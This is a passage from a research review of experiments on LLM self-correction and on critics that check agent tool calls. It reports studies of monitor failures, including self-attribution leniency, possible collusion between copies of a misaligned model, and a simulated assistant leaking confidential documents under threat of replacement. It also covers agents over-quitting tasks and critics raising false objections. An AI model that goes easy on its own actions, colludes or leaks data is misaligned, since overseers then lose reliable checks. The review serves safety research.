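Tsui also took errors that models had made and failed to correct, and presented them as the user's. The models then caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. This is encouraging for a fresh-context check, but the benefit is modest. Experiments on self-attribution bias directly test whether a model's verdict on an action also depends on who the action is attributed to.

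Training can shrink the blind spot. The typical example in ordinary training data contains no correction words such as "wait" or "hold on", while the typical example written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, contains dozens. Tsui fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models. Its blind spot shrank by 76.0%, even though the tests involved mathematics and over 98% of the examples did not. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. One of them, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, recovered from 91.6% of arithmetic errors presented as its own and 88.9% of those presented as the user's.

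Many current agents run on reasoning models, which correct some of their errors before they propose anything. The blind spot of 2023-style chat models is therefore a poor guide to these agents, and there may be fewer errors left to find in a later round of argument. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports consistent improvement from iterative refinement in DeepSeek-R1, with diminishing returns as the chain of corrections grows longer.

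### Right answers under challenge

Newer models improve in some tests without outside help. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models one round to revise their answers at zero temperature, with no new information. They counted how many answers went from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Dividing the first count by the number of initially wrong answers, and the second by the number of initially right ones, gives the rates that matter for a self-test. The tests included logic puzzles and multiple-choice reasoning questions. The puzzles ask for true and false values that satisfy a formula, and these values are hard to find but easy to check.

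| Model | Logic: right answers lost | Logic: wrong answers repaired | Reasoning: right answers lost | Reasoning: wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6% | 50% | 35% | 12% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 74% | 38% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1% | 68% | 8% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1% | 58% | 23% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0% | 100% | 3% | 25% |

Self-correction works best on the logic puzzles, where the model can test its answer against each part of the formula and almost never gives up an answer that passes. On the reasoning questions, two of the five models lost more right answers than they gained. On a set of expert-level multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro abandoned 27% of its right answers and Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned 77%, though many of Haiku's right answers may have been lucky guesses.

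On the reasoning questions, the best model changed 3.5% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 25% of its wrong answers. By the reversal calculation, even these rates lower accuracy when more than 88% of the initial answers are right. An agent's proposed actions are usually right more often than that.

Stav and colleagues had two other models rate the reasoning tasks by how easy their answers are to verify. The higher the rating, the more self-correction helped (a rank correlation of 0.65). This suggests that a self-test should help more with objections about what the user permitted, which are easier to verify, than with objections about effects on colleagues' work. The study did not compare methods using equal compute, so some of the gains might have come from answering more than once.

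*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) compared refinement with and without a written critique and found some evidence that the critique itself helps. Adding the critique raised a small model's score on 500 maths problems from 55.6% to 58.0%. The gains were smaller for a stronger model. Repeated refinement turned only a limited number of correct answers into wrong ones.

A second round of review can also find more errors while raising more false objections. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to review 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. On average, one review in a fresh session found 2.64 of the five errors and raised 5.23 false objections. In another version, the reviewer asked questions, a new copy of the model answered them, and a second fresh reviewer saw the exchange. The two rounds together found 3.03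 errors and raised 8.47 false objections. The copy answering the questions had only the document to go on, so the second round added argument but no outside facts.

Repeating the review without showing the earlier exchange slightly increased the number of errors found, to 3.10, but raised the number of false objections to 9.70. Song's explanation is that a prompt to look again calls for findings whether or not any remain. Some reviewers also moved from reviewing the document to criticising the answers in the conversation. A prompt that forbade this reduced false objections only slightly.

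Song concludes that one round is best, but that depends on a measure that gives false objections and missed errors similar weight. For an irreversible action, finding more errors could justify the additional false objections. The count of false objections may also be too high, because an automatic matcher treated any finding other than the five planted errors as false. The general pattern still fits the theory that further rounds catch few errors and raise many false alarms.

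Neither Song nor Stav and colleagues measured how often a critic drops a sound objection after hearing a reply. The question-and-answer version comes closest to testing this, and its second reviewer did about as well with the answers as with the questions alone. However, that reviewer wasn't defending an earlier verdict, and the answers weren't meant to get anything approved. Huang and colleagues' tests suggest that critics may drop sound objections, since models in those tests abandoned correct positions when simply asked to look again.

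### The errors that stronger models keep

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) proposes that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes, but that the ones that remain may be harder for it to correct. Li tested three models on 500 relatively hard arithmetic problems, then asked each to verify its solutions without giving it any outside information. DeepSeek-Chat got 94% right and corrected 5 of its 30 errors. GPT-3.5 got 66% right and corrected 45 of 168, and Claude 3 Haiku got 70% right and corrected 43 of 148.

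The strongest model corrected 17% of its errors, compared with 27% and 29% for the others. Its rate is based on only 30 errors, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 35%, which includes both of the other rates. All three models are now old. Li's explanation is that weaker models make calculation mistakes, which a second look can fix, while stronger ones misread the problem. The models classified their own errors, so the evidence for this is suggestive at best. If the explanation holds for agents, the errors left for the self-test to catch will include many actions based on a misunderstanding of the task, and the critic will start with the same misunderstanding.

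Li reports much higher correction rates over up to three rounds, 68% for GPT-3.5 and 61% for Claude 3 Haiku, but these rates are not evidence that repetition helps in practice. Li used the answer key to put only wrong answers into the loop and to count the best result from any round, so the rates again leave out cases where the model changes a correct answer to a wrong one. GPT-3.5 also recognised 82% of its wrong answers as wrong, but a model that calls every answer wrong would recognise all of them, so this figure doesn't show that GPT-3.5 can tell wrong answers from right ones.

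In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the right answers to questions they had failed. Each model used the answer to write itself a hint that didn't reveal it, then tried the question again with the hint but not the answer. Accuracy rose by only 4.4% on average, and reasoning models gained no more than the others. Longer hints went with smaller gains, partly because they contained more repetition and irrelevant statements.

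The researchers treat this as an upper limit on what such models could do without the answer. But it concerns explaining an error more than detecting one, because the prompt had already told the model it was wrong. A self-test needs less, since a critic can block an action without explaining what is wrong with it. Argument still can't supply a missing fact. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes this limit for feedback from the model itself.

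### Feedback from outside

Another model's criticism can help, but it is easy to compare it unfairly with self-criticism. In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) had the small model Mistral-7B revise its answers over five rounds. The questions invited stereotypes about social groups but lacked the facts needed to choose a group, so the right answer was always "unknown", and a model that always gave that answer would score 100%. On questions about age, accuracy rose from 58.6% to 87.0% when Mistral-7B was only told to avoid bias, and to 98.8% when it received written feedback from DeepSeek's chat model. But it reached 99.3% without the other model when it wrote out its own reasoning before answering. The difference between 87.0% and 98.8% is therefore due less to the use of a second model than it first appears.

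The study also found that models that had made their text less toxic often couldn't tell which of two of their own versions was less toxic. A self-test relies on this kind of recognition to reach a verdict, so success at revising text is weak evidence that a model can serve as its own critic.

Exact feedback helps much more, at least in the best models. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write texts under rules that a program could check, such as an exact word count or required words in fixed positions. After each draft, the program gave the model a complete and correct list of the remaining violations. Within eight revisions, GPT-5.6 Sol satisfied all the rules in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, averaged over three kinds of rules. The weakest model, the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, did so in 17.4%.

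Llama 3.1 8B finished 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points ahead of the other small models when it started from the same drafts as they did, so the weaker models' failures weren't due to bad first drafts. Failing models often returned to a draft that the program had already rejected. Deleting the earlier conversation changed how often they escaped these loops, but it didn't reliably improve the final result.

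For an agent, the equivalent of the program's report is a probe that returns everything wrong with an action. Real probes rarely do this, as the lookup in the branch example showed. Still, Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that, with a strong model, the quality of the probe is likely to matter more than the agent's ability to act on it. With a weak model, the agent can propose the same faulty command again even after a perfect report, and only a block would keep that command from running.

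## Experiments on critics that can stop an agent's action

In a few experiments, a critic can send back an agent's tool call, replace it or hold it until the critic approves. Tang and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a self-test. They measured how far agents act on what they know about risks, then built a verifier to close the gap between that knowledge and the agents' actions.

### Knowing a risk, spotting it and avoiding it

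The tests ran in ToolEmu, an environment in which a language model simulates the tools. When an agent issues a command to move money or unlock a door, this model writes the response the real system might give, so a mistake harms nobody. Tang and colleagues ran several agents on ToolEmu's 144 scenarios and collected 934 runs. Another language model, the safety evaluator, marked 524 as containing a risky action. After removing near-duplicates and filtering the rest by hand, the researchers kept 328.

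Each of these runs supplied a case for three tests. In the knowledge test, the model reads a short summary of the situation and the action and says whether the action is risky. In the identification test, it judges the actual record of commands and responses. In the execution test, it takes over the run just before the risky action and continues as the agent. The evaluator scores the result from 0 to 3, and only a 3 (certainly no risk) passes.

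All nine models passed the knowledge test in over 98% of cases, the identification test in about 60% to 88%, and the execution test in only about 5% to 26%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99.7%, 88.4% and 18.3%. The gap between identification and execution was not smaller in more capable models (its rank correlation with a general measure of capability was −0.06). The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 identified 88.4% of the risks but avoided only 15.6%.

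The first two tests contain only risky cases, so a model that labeled everything risky would score 100% on both. They measure how many dangerous actions a model catches, but not how many harmless ones it would wrongly flag. The summaries in the knowledge test also make the critic's task easier. A model wrote them with access to a list of risky patterns, and a summary may state outright that the agent failed to check something. A critic reading the raw record would have to notice the missing check itself.

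The identification and execution scores aren't directly comparable either, because an agent fails the execution test for creating even a possible mild risk. Some of the failures are debatable. In one, a user asked the agent to delete all tasks with "Test" in the title. Claude 3 Opus deleted two, one about studying for a maths exam and one about a project presentation. Both were still in progress, so the agent should perhaps have asked first, but the request arguably covered them. Even so, the stricter standard is unlikely to explain the average drop from 78.2% to 13.3%.

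### How the verifier works

In Tang and colleagues' loop, a separate call to the base model, named the abstractor, first restates the run in general terms. It is instructed to mention whether the agent asked the user for confirmation and to leave out any assessment of risk. The verifier then reads this description, and any objection goes back to the agent. The loop allows at most k critiques.

The main experiments used a single critique. The verifier can force the agent to reconsider, but the procedure as described does not require the verifier to approve the agent's next proposal, so the verifier cannot block an action.

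One published example with GPT-4o mini illustrates the difference. A user asked the agent to send last month's Bitcoin trades to "my accountant" and to take the address from a file, which listed three accountants. The agent proposed an email to the first. The verifier, used here without the abstractor, objected that the date range was wrong and that email could expose financial data. The agent fetched the right trades and proposed saving them to the user's computer. The verifier objected again, although the user had asked for a file and saving it locally would not send data to anyone. The agent then skipped the save and emailed the first accountant, apparently with the old trades file attached.

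The verifier therefore flagged a harmless step but not the actual problem, the choice between three addresses. With the abstractor, the summary showed that the agent had found several addresses and written to one without asking the user. The verifier flagged the missing consent, and the agent stopped to ask the user to confirm the address.

In another example, the agent was about to switch a pedestrian light to "walk". The verifier's objection cited an error that does not appear in the record, but it also warned against changing a light without validation. The agent looked up the state of the lights, found that the crossing traffic had green, and declined to make the switch. The objection, though partly wrong, was useful because it prompted this check.

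### How much the verifier adds

The table gives the share of the 328 execution cases in which each agent stayed completely safe.

| Model | Agent alone | Agent with a safety prompt | Agent with verifier and abstractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 25.6% | 50.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
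| GPT-4o mini | 8.5% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4 | 18.6% | 49.1% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11.3% | 42.1% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |

On average, the pass rate rises from 14.0% to 69.3%. This is the 55.3-point gain that Tang and colleagues report as their main result. But the verifier's prompt contains rules that the unaided agent never saw, such as asking the user before a risky tool call. The safety prompt gives essentially the same rules to the agent itself, which raises the average to 45.3%. So more than half of the gain is available without a critic. The verifier's own contribution is the remaining 24.0 points. (The paper's text gives 28.2, which doesn't match its table.)

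An average gain of 24 points is still large, and it is the best evidence in this literature that a critic running on the same model as the agent can stop actions the agent would otherwise take. The gain varies widely between models. GPT-4o mini gained 44.8 points over the safety prompt, while the other seven models gained 21.0 on average. DeepSeek-R1 gained only 8.9 because the safety prompt alone had already brought it to 69.2%. If other reasoning models resemble it, a verifier would add less to the agents now in use, but one model is weak evidence for that.

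Tang and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini to test the parts of their method. The verifier was safer with the abstractor than without it, and small-scale checks on other models gave the same result. They also varied k, the number of critiques. Most of the improvement in safety and helpfulness came from the first critique, and later ones made the verifier only slightly safer. They therefore chose to use one critique, which also limits computation.

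Helpfulness was nearly the same with the verifier as with the safety prompt. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average was 0.72 for the unaided agents, 1.17 with the safety prompt and 1.18 with the verifier. Without GPT-4o mini, the average was slightly lower with the verifier (1.19) than with the safety prompt (1.22). The comparison excludes Llama 3.1 8B because it struggled to complete tasks at all when it received critiques.

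These scores don't measure how often the verifier would disrupt ordinary work, because all 328 cases come from runs in which an agent had done something risky. Stopping to ask the user is often the right response in such cases, so a verifier that objected to everything might score well on both safety and helpfulness. For the same reason, the unaided agents' 86% failure rate doesn't measure how often agents take risks in normal use.

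The safety scores are also open to doubt because a language model assigned them using criteria close to the verifier's. It was instructed to check whether the agent made risky tool calls without the user's permission. If both miss the same dangerous action, that action passes the verifier and is then scored as safe. The emulated tools could also have made some risks easier or harder to see than they would be in a real system. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the percentages describe agents that few people would deploy today.

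### Stopping without a critic

An agent can also stop without any critic if it has permission to give up. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested this with 12 models on ToolEmu's 144 scenarios. The users' requests are harmless but leave out important information. In one scenario, a user wants to give Alice Smith delivery access to a house, and an agent that acts without the missing information could let in the wrong person.

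The researchers compared three prompts. The first was an ordinary agent prompt, and the second also allowed the agent to quit at any time. The third required the agent to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. A colleague who had never seen ToolEmu wrote the third prompt, so its wording wasn't fitted to the test. The table shows five of the models, with both scores on a scale from 0 to 3.

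| Model | Safety, ordinary prompt | Safety, may quit | Safety, must quit if in doubt | Tasks quit under the strictest prompt | Helpfulness, ordinary and strictest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 1.46 | 2.22 | 72% | 1.05, 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.27 | 1.87 | 58% | 1.16, 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 1.75 | 2.11 | 12% | 1.96, 1.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1.14 | 19% | 1.06, 1.12 |
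| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 8% | 0.76, 0.85 |

Allowing agents to quit raised safety by only 0.17 on average across the 12 models, while telling them to quit when in doubt raised it by 0.40. The option to quit therefore improves safety little unless the agent also has a reason to use it. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 on average, while most of the open models changed little.

Helpfulness fell by 0.03 on average, which Bonagiri and colleagues take as a sign that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly. That is plausible for the study's scenarios, which are all incomplete by design, but the study did not test everyday tasks. An agent that quit 72% of those would be close to useless. GPT-5 may be a better example to follow, since it had the highest safety score under the ordinary prompt and came close to Claude's best score while quitting far less often.

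This result is a baseline that a self-test's critic has to beat, because an instruction in the agent's own prompt takes almost no extra compute, whereas every critique requires at least one more model call. On ToolEmu's scale, GPT-4o's safety score rose by 0.97 with the instruction to quit. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, it rose by 1.06 with the safety prompt and by 1.52 with the verifier. The two experiments used different cases and scorers, so the comparison is rough, but it again suggests that instructions produce much of the gain and a critic adds some more.

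### Critics that check every step

Some systems check every action, not only high-risk ones. *LLM-Cave* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a small game in which an agent searches a cave for gold. The agent can't see the pits or the monster, but it senses a breeze next to a pit and a stench next to the monster, and has to work out which squares are safe. Before each move, the program calls the same model a second time, as a critic, to score the proposed move from 0 to 1 based on the current observations. If the score is below 0.7, the program makes the move the critic suggests instead.

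GPT-4o mini found the gold in 50.67% of 150 games with the critic, compared with 44.00% without it. If the two sets of games are independent samples, chance would produce a difference of ten games or more about a quarter of the time. The critic also doubled the time per step and nearly doubled the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Four stronger models without a critic did better than GPT-4o mini with one, with success rates from 65% to 78%.

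Li and colleagues write that the critic makes fatal moves much rarer, but their results table lists gold, points and dead monsters, not how often the agent died. They also don't count how often the critic replaced a good move. That count matters more here than in a self-test, because a critic that picks the next move can cause an accident as well as prevent one.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter experiment. Its agents solve planning problems, such as stacking blocks or moving patients between hospital beds. A program checks every action against the exact rules, so no language model has to judge whether an action was allowed. One forbidden action ends the attempt, as an irreversible mistake might. The agent can look up the current state at any time.

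In one version, a critic had to approve each action and the agent's claim to have finished. The critic was a separate call to the same model with the same history, and it could not look anything up. If it rejected a proposal, the agent received the reason and could try again, but each proposal used one of a limited number of calls. Four models without reasoning training each attempted 40 solvable tasks. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

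| How the attempt ended | Without a critic | With a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reached | 37 | 31 |
| Forbidden action | 107 | 105 |
| Calls used up | 1 | 24 |
| Agent stopped without reaching the goal | 15 | 0 |

The critic could block every forbidden action, yet the number of forbidden actions hardly fell. It did eliminate premature claims of success. Attempts that might have ended with such a claim, and a few that might have succeeded, seem instead to have run until they used up their calls. On ten further tasks that had no solution, agents with a critic never recognised that the task was unsolvable, while agents without one did in 5 of 40 attempts.

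The likely reason is that the critic had no better information than the agent. Most of the forbidden actions came from a wrong belief about the current state, which a lookup could have corrected. But the agents looked up the state before only 6.7% of their actions with the critic and 6.4% without it, so the critic's objections did not lead to more lookups. A test that relies on argument alone can be expected to fail this way when the agent has misjudged the facts.

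Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues ran each configuration once, and with 40 tasks per model, only a difference of at least 22.5 percentage points would have been statistically reliable, so the small changes in success are weak evidence of harm. The study also covered only one kind of error, breaking the rules of a planning problem. A critic may be better at noticing that the user never permitted an action. The researchers recommend using an exact validator to intercept forbidden actions, but this is only possible where someone can write down the rules.

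Giving the critic access to the facts doesn't remove every problem. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested a critic that could investigate a copy of the environment but was told to change nothing in it. If it found a fault, it sent the agent a critique and a corrected next step. It gave this advice after a step, so it had no veto. The researchers compared the critic with the agent's own reflection, an action from a stronger model, and guidance based on the agent's earlier mistakes.

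They took 1,864 completed runs by two agents, based on Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B. For each kind of help, they returned to every step before the last, intervened there and let the agent continue to the end. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings, including endings for runs that had been going well. In AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, every kind of help, when given at a random step, lowered the average score of successful runs. The drop was as large as 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, on a scale where a solved task counts as 1. Part of this loss is due to chance, because an agent restarted from the same step without help may also act differently.

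Intervening once in every AppWorld run lowered Qwen's success rate by 9.9 percentage points overall. A program that learned when to intervene raised the score by 7.8 points on average across 12 combinations of agent, task set and timing. It used guidance from past mistakes, which worked better than the critic for this purpose, and its settings were chosen to leave most successful runs alone. When the researchers let it intervene in almost every run, the gain shrank in nine of the 12 combinations. Developers face the same choice when they set the trigger for a self-test, and these results favour a narrow trigger.

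### A critic with documents to check

The most favourable results come from Roy and Singh's insurance system. Its critic only advises, but it can check the agent's claims against documents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as both the agent and the critic. On 500 cases with decisions from expert underwriters, the agent's recommendations matched the experts' in 92% of cases without the critic and 96% with it. The agent wrongly recommended accepting 18 risky applications without the critic and 5 with it.

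Wrong refusals also fell, from 2% to 1% of cases, so the critic did not achieve this simply by refusing more often. It identified 87% of the genuine problems. One restaurant said in its application that it served no alcohol, but the attached menu listed a full bar. The agent alone missed the contradiction and recommended the standard terms, while the critic noticed it. Both documents were already in the model's input, so the critic could find the contradiction by reading more carefully.

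The critic improved accuracy more in difficult cases, from 85% to 93% in the 150 most complex ones but only from 98% to 99% in the 100 simplest. It added about five minutes to a 15-minute process and nearly doubled the cost of the model calls, from $0.29 to $0.55 per case. The experiment does not show whether the critic helps against prompt injection, because none of the 15 attacks that Roy and Singh tried worked on the agent even without the critic.

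They describe their figures as upper bounds, because curated cases are tidier than real applications. Their comparison also doesn't show whether the adversarial role matters, because the system with the critic makes more model calls and they did not test an agent that used the extra calls to review its own draft.

### Later rounds and harmless actions

These experiments differ in what the critic can do, and few of them measure repetition or false alarms.

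| Experiment | Power over the action | Evidence on further rounds | Evidence on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Sends it back | One model, GPT-4o mini | None; all cases are risky |
| Bonagiri and colleagues | The agent ends its own task | None | None; all requests are incomplete |
| Li and colleagues, cave game | Replaces it | None | None |
| Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues | Blocks it until approved | First and later critiques not separated | Lost successes and timeouts only |
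| Li and colleagues, interventions | Advises after a step | Up to five interventions per run | Harm to successful runs |
| Roy and Singh | Advises a person | None; one cycle only | False objections and wrong refusals |

Only two of these experiments separate the effect of the first check from that of later ones. In Tang and colleagues' test, most of the gain came with the first critique. Li, Duan and colleagues allowed up to five interventions in a run, but a single intervention achieved at least 70% of the best gain for every method that helped. Their later interventions came at other steps of the run, so they were not further rounds on the same action.

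Tang and colleagues' loop stops as soon as the verifier accepts an action, so it never re-examines an accepted action. None of these experiments measures how many dangerous actions a second round catches after the first has approved them, so they don't directly test the calculation in which three rounds cut the miss rate from 40% to 6.4%.

There is almost as little evidence on harmless actions. Roy and Singh report a false-positive rate of 12%, but this is the share of the critic's objections that were unfounded, not the share of harmless actions it objected to. The critic raised unfounded concerns in about 5% of all cases. In their underwriting setting, an objection leads to a revision and takes some of an underwriter's time, whereas an objection from a blocking critic would stop the agent's work.

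Their net gain of about 20 correct answers in 500 and the significance level they report (p = 0.003) suggest, as a rough estimate, that revision corrected 30 to 40 wrong recommendations and made 10 to 16 right ones wrong, or about 2% to 4% of the right ones. By Reitich's formula, a critic with these rates would lower accuracy if more than about 97% of the recommendations were right before revision. An agent's tool calls may well be right more often than that, so a developer who copied this design would need to use the critic only for high-risk operations or let it block an action without rewriting it.

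## Experiments on how models judge their own actions and those of others

Tang and colleagues' verifier reads a summary of what the agent did, much as an outside reviewer would. A simpler check is to ask the agent, in the conversation where it proposed the action, whether the action is safe. This also takes less compute, because the model can reuse the computation it has already done on the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost by checking this way. They found that models tend to rate an action as more correct or less risky when the conversation implies that they took it themselves, and they named this tendency self-attribution bias.

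### The same action judged in three places

The model rates the same piece of code in the response that contains it (same turn), one turn later (next turn), or in a new conversation where the user presents the code without saying who wrote it (fresh context). Because the code is identical, its style or quality can't explain a difference in the ratings.

The researchers say they tested ten models, but they list eleven, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. For one task, they took problems that a weaker model had failed to solve from SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from software projects. They had each model write a patch (a change to the code) and asked for a rating of its correctness from 0 to 10. The tests included in SWE-bench showed which patches were correct.

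The AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the ratings separated passing from failing patches. It is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect rater scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores 0.5. The AUROC was 0.99 for ratings given in a fresh context, but 0.92 for those given in the next turn and 0.89 for those given in the same turn.

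These drops could matter a great deal to a check that has to allow or block an action, even though they look small. The last column of the table shows the share of failing patches that would get through if a developer set the threshold to reject 5% of the passing ones. These shares are illustrative rather than measured, because they assume that the ratings in both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread.

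| Where the model gives its rating | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order | Illustrative miss rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | 1% | 5% |
| Next turn | 0.92 | 8% | 37% |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 11% | 46% |

A stricter threshold can't undo the damage, because the bias raised the ratings of failing patches more than those of passing ones.

The paper is inconsistent about which model these numbers describe. According to the figure caption, GPT-5 rated its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rated them for comparison. The main text instead describes Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor. The caption is more specific and probably right. Either way, the numbers describe one model's judgement of its own code, not an average over all ten models.

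To test how models judge security, Khullar and colleagues planted code comments that looked like maintainers' notes and encouraged unsafe practices, such as insecure shell commands. They kept only the patches where the model had followed these notes, then asked whether to approve each one. In one setting, self-attribution made approval five times as likely, though they don't tie this figure to a particular model. All the patches were insecure, so the test can measure the bias's effect on the miss rate but not on the false-alarm rate.

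The most extreme shifts came in simulated office work, where an assistant under threat of replacement can forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when the conversation presented the leak as its own action. (The list of tested models has Opus 4.1 instead.) Such large drops were uncommon, but equally large increases were five to ten times rarer. The drops matter more for a self-test than the average shift, because no sensible threshold would block an action rated 0. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the study, reports a smaller effect for phishing links, with models rating a click 20% less risky after the researchers had forced them to make it than when they judged it in isolation.

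### Stated authorship, reasoning and other models' actions

In fresh contexts, telling a model who wrote an insecure patch had little effect on its rating of the patch. Its average rating typically varied by less than half a point, whether the prompt attributed the patch to that model, to another model or to nobody. A fresh-context check therefore doesn't need to hide where the action came from. The researchers varied the attribution only in fresh contexts, so the result doesn't show whether a line such as "another engineer proposed this" would remove the bias inside the original conversation.

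A larger budget for hidden reasoning also didn't consistently change the bias when Claude Sonnet 4 rated the security of its own patches. Longer reasoning weakened the bias in some cases, perhaps because the conversation then looked less like the model's own work. This test covers one model and one task, and none of the tests repeated the critique over several rounds. Still, the result gives developers little reason to expect that further rounds of argument in the same conversation would remove the bias.

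The bias is easy to overlook in testing because it mostly disappears when a model judges work it didn't produce. When models rated each other's patches as if they were their own, ratings were inflated mainly for patches the rater had actually written. Claude Sonnet 4's ratings of GPT-5's patches had an AUROC of 0.99 in both the same-turn and next-turn versions. Developers often test a monitor on stored actions from other sources, and here such a test would have suggested that the monitor was nearly perfect.

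When the conversation falsely presented an essay as the model's own, seven of ten models rated it more harshly on average. But in 200 computer-use scenarios, many of them about scams and malware, some models were more lenient toward actions falsely presented as their own. The bias toward leniency is therefore strongest on-policy, when models judge output they actually produced, but it also appears in some off-policy tests.

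Khullar and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks and prompts are simple. They didn't study long, multi-turn sessions or agents that compress a conversation into a summary, and they had few cases in which a model took a seriously harmful action of its own accord. The near-perfect AUROC in a fresh context suggests that most of the failing patches were easy to recognise. A reader of their post about the paper on LessWrong, an online forum, questioned whether the models are good judges of code in general, because almost all of them seemed to rate GPT-5's patches lower than those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano.

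As a remedy, the researchers suggest copying the transcript and the proposed action into a new context and asking for the verdict there. In a reply on LessWrong, they report that models judging patches this way were hardly more lenient towards their own than towards other models'. The critic can still read what the user authorised, but it reads the transcript as a document rather than as a conversation it took part in. Whether to include the agent's reasoning is a separate decision. The copied transcript also includes any injected instructions, so the new context removes a source of leniency but doesn't protect the critic from prompt injection.

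The finding also means that a monitor's leniency is weak evidence of a hidden goal. Copies of a misaligned model might deliberately approve each other's harmful actions, which would look much like self-attribution bias. But Khullar and colleagues saw this leniency in models they consider very unlikely to be scheming.

Another experiment found a much smaller benefit from a fresh context. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had a model review 30 pieces of its own work that contained planted errors, as in Song's test of repeated rounds. Reviews were scored by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of errors found and the share of objections that were correct. A single review scored 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original session, a difference that chance could explain. Song excluded one same-session run because its records could not be verified.

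The two studies may be compatible. Song planted the errors, so even the reviewer in the original session was looking for mistakes that the model hadn't made, and self-attribution bias is weakest in that situation. The reviewer in the fresh session also lacked the original request, so the comparison changed two things at once. The evidence against repeated review in the same session is clearer, since a second review there scored 21.7%, significantly less than a review in a fresh session. Starting each round of a self-test in a new context is safer than continuing the same conversation.

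### Preference for one's own output

Even in a fresh context, a model may favour an action because it resembles what the model would have done itself. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) studied a related tendency called self-preference, in which a model favours its own texts over those of other models or people. They found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own texts from others' with some accuracy. After fine-tuning, a model's self-preference rose linearly with its ability to recognise its own texts.

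Self-preference appears when a model compares different texts, whereas self-attribution bias changes the rating of a single text. The distinction matters because self-preference can be justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that much of the self-preference of capable models was legitimate because their answers were better. Harmful self-preference remained, especially on tasks where the judge's own answer was wrong. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers but favoured the ones they gave more strongly. Long reasoning before the verdict reduced this harmful preference, but its effect on self-attribution bias was inconsistent.

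Some of the evidence for self-preference may reflect poor judgement in general. A model that can't solve a problem may vote for a wrong answer whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* corrects for this by comparing a judge's votes when it evaluates itself with its votes when it evaluates another model. After this correction, only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant. Either problem weakens a self-test, because the critic approves the wrong answer.

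### Checking the work of another model

Using a different model as the critic might reduce both problems. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 open models in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using nine sets of questions about logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. Each verifier received a question and an answer, reasoned in writing, and then accepted or rejected the answer. This resembles a fresh-context check because the verifier doesn't see the conversation that produced the answer.

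The models that were better at answering questions were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family (related models of different sizes), and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Lu and colleagues measured the benefit of a check as verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If 70% of a model's answers are correct, and 80% of the answers that pass the check are correct, the gain is 10 percentage points. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other families.

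Part of that difference comes from how gains are measured. A model that answers 95% of questions correctly can gain at most five points from checking itself, but far more from checking a weak model from another family. Among pairs of different models, verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike, which is more direct evidence that similarity matters.

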